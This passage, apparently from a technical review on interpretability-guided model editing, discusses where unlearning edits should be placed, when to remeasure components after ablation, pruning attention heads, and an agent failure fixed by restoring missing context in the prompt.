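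For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the method that was given the storage site. That method also used a different training objective from the others, so its advantage elsewhere may not come only from the location. Scattered single weights are also an unusual storage site. A method that edits whole matrices can't match such a site closely, and a normal model may not confine its memories in this way.

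Still, the experiment goes beyond the tests by Hase and colleagues and by Wang and Veitch, which measured only whether an edit changed the output. Edits at many locations can do that. SimNPO changed the output nearly as well as the comparison method, even though it missed the storage site. The location may matter little for producing a new answer but more for preventing the old one from coming back.

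### When is it worth measuring again after an edit?

None of these studies compares measuring once at the start with remeasuring after every edit. The closest evidence comes from pruning, where Bair and colleagues found that five greedy rounds of removal disabled swearing much more thoroughly than removing the top five heads from one sweep. A sensible policy on when to remeasure therefore has to depend partly on what each kind of edit needs.

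Remeasuring after ablation is most useful for removing a behaviour, because one backup component left intact can be enough to preserve it. It matters less for adding a behaviour through steering, which needs only one effective location and can be tested directly on the model's output. Unlearning edits need the stricter test of trying to recover the information, because a copy may survive even when the edit works on the original prompts.

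Testing the behaviour itself takes far less computation than another sweep, so it should come first. In the example of P and Q, a single run after pruning P shows that most of the behaviour remains. Another sweep is then worthwhile because it can find Q. If the behaviour is gone on varied prompts and doesn't return after further training, another sweep is unlikely to change what the researcher does next.

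Nguyen and colleagues used 741 evaluations to test each of SmolLM3's 576 heads alone and then combinations of the best ten. Testing every group of three heads would take about 31.7 million. As they acknowledge, their search misses heads that help only when removed together with others. After removing the best head, a second sweep would need 575 more evaluations and could find a useful partner outside the original ten. Those extra evaluations are worth running for a permanent change to a model that many people will use, but perhaps not for a quick experiment.

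Fine-tuning is another reason to remeasure. Pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but fine-tuning can change what the remaining components do, so the old scores may no longer apply, especially when all layers are trained.

Remeasurement can also shrink a set that is too large. The researcher can ablate the whole set, then restore one component at a time. If the behaviour stays absent, that component should stay restored in later tests, because two heads may bring the behaviour back only when both are active. For the 30-head community in GPT-2 small, one pass would take 30 runs to test copying and another 30 to check ordinary text, less than half of a full sweep of the model's 144 heads.

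Some failures can be fixed without searching inside the model. Zavattari and colleagues studied agents that, in 45% to 67% of episodes, asked a question, received the answer and then asked the question again. The software hadn't shown the agents their earlier question. In the two models where the team added it to the prompt, the failure disappeared.
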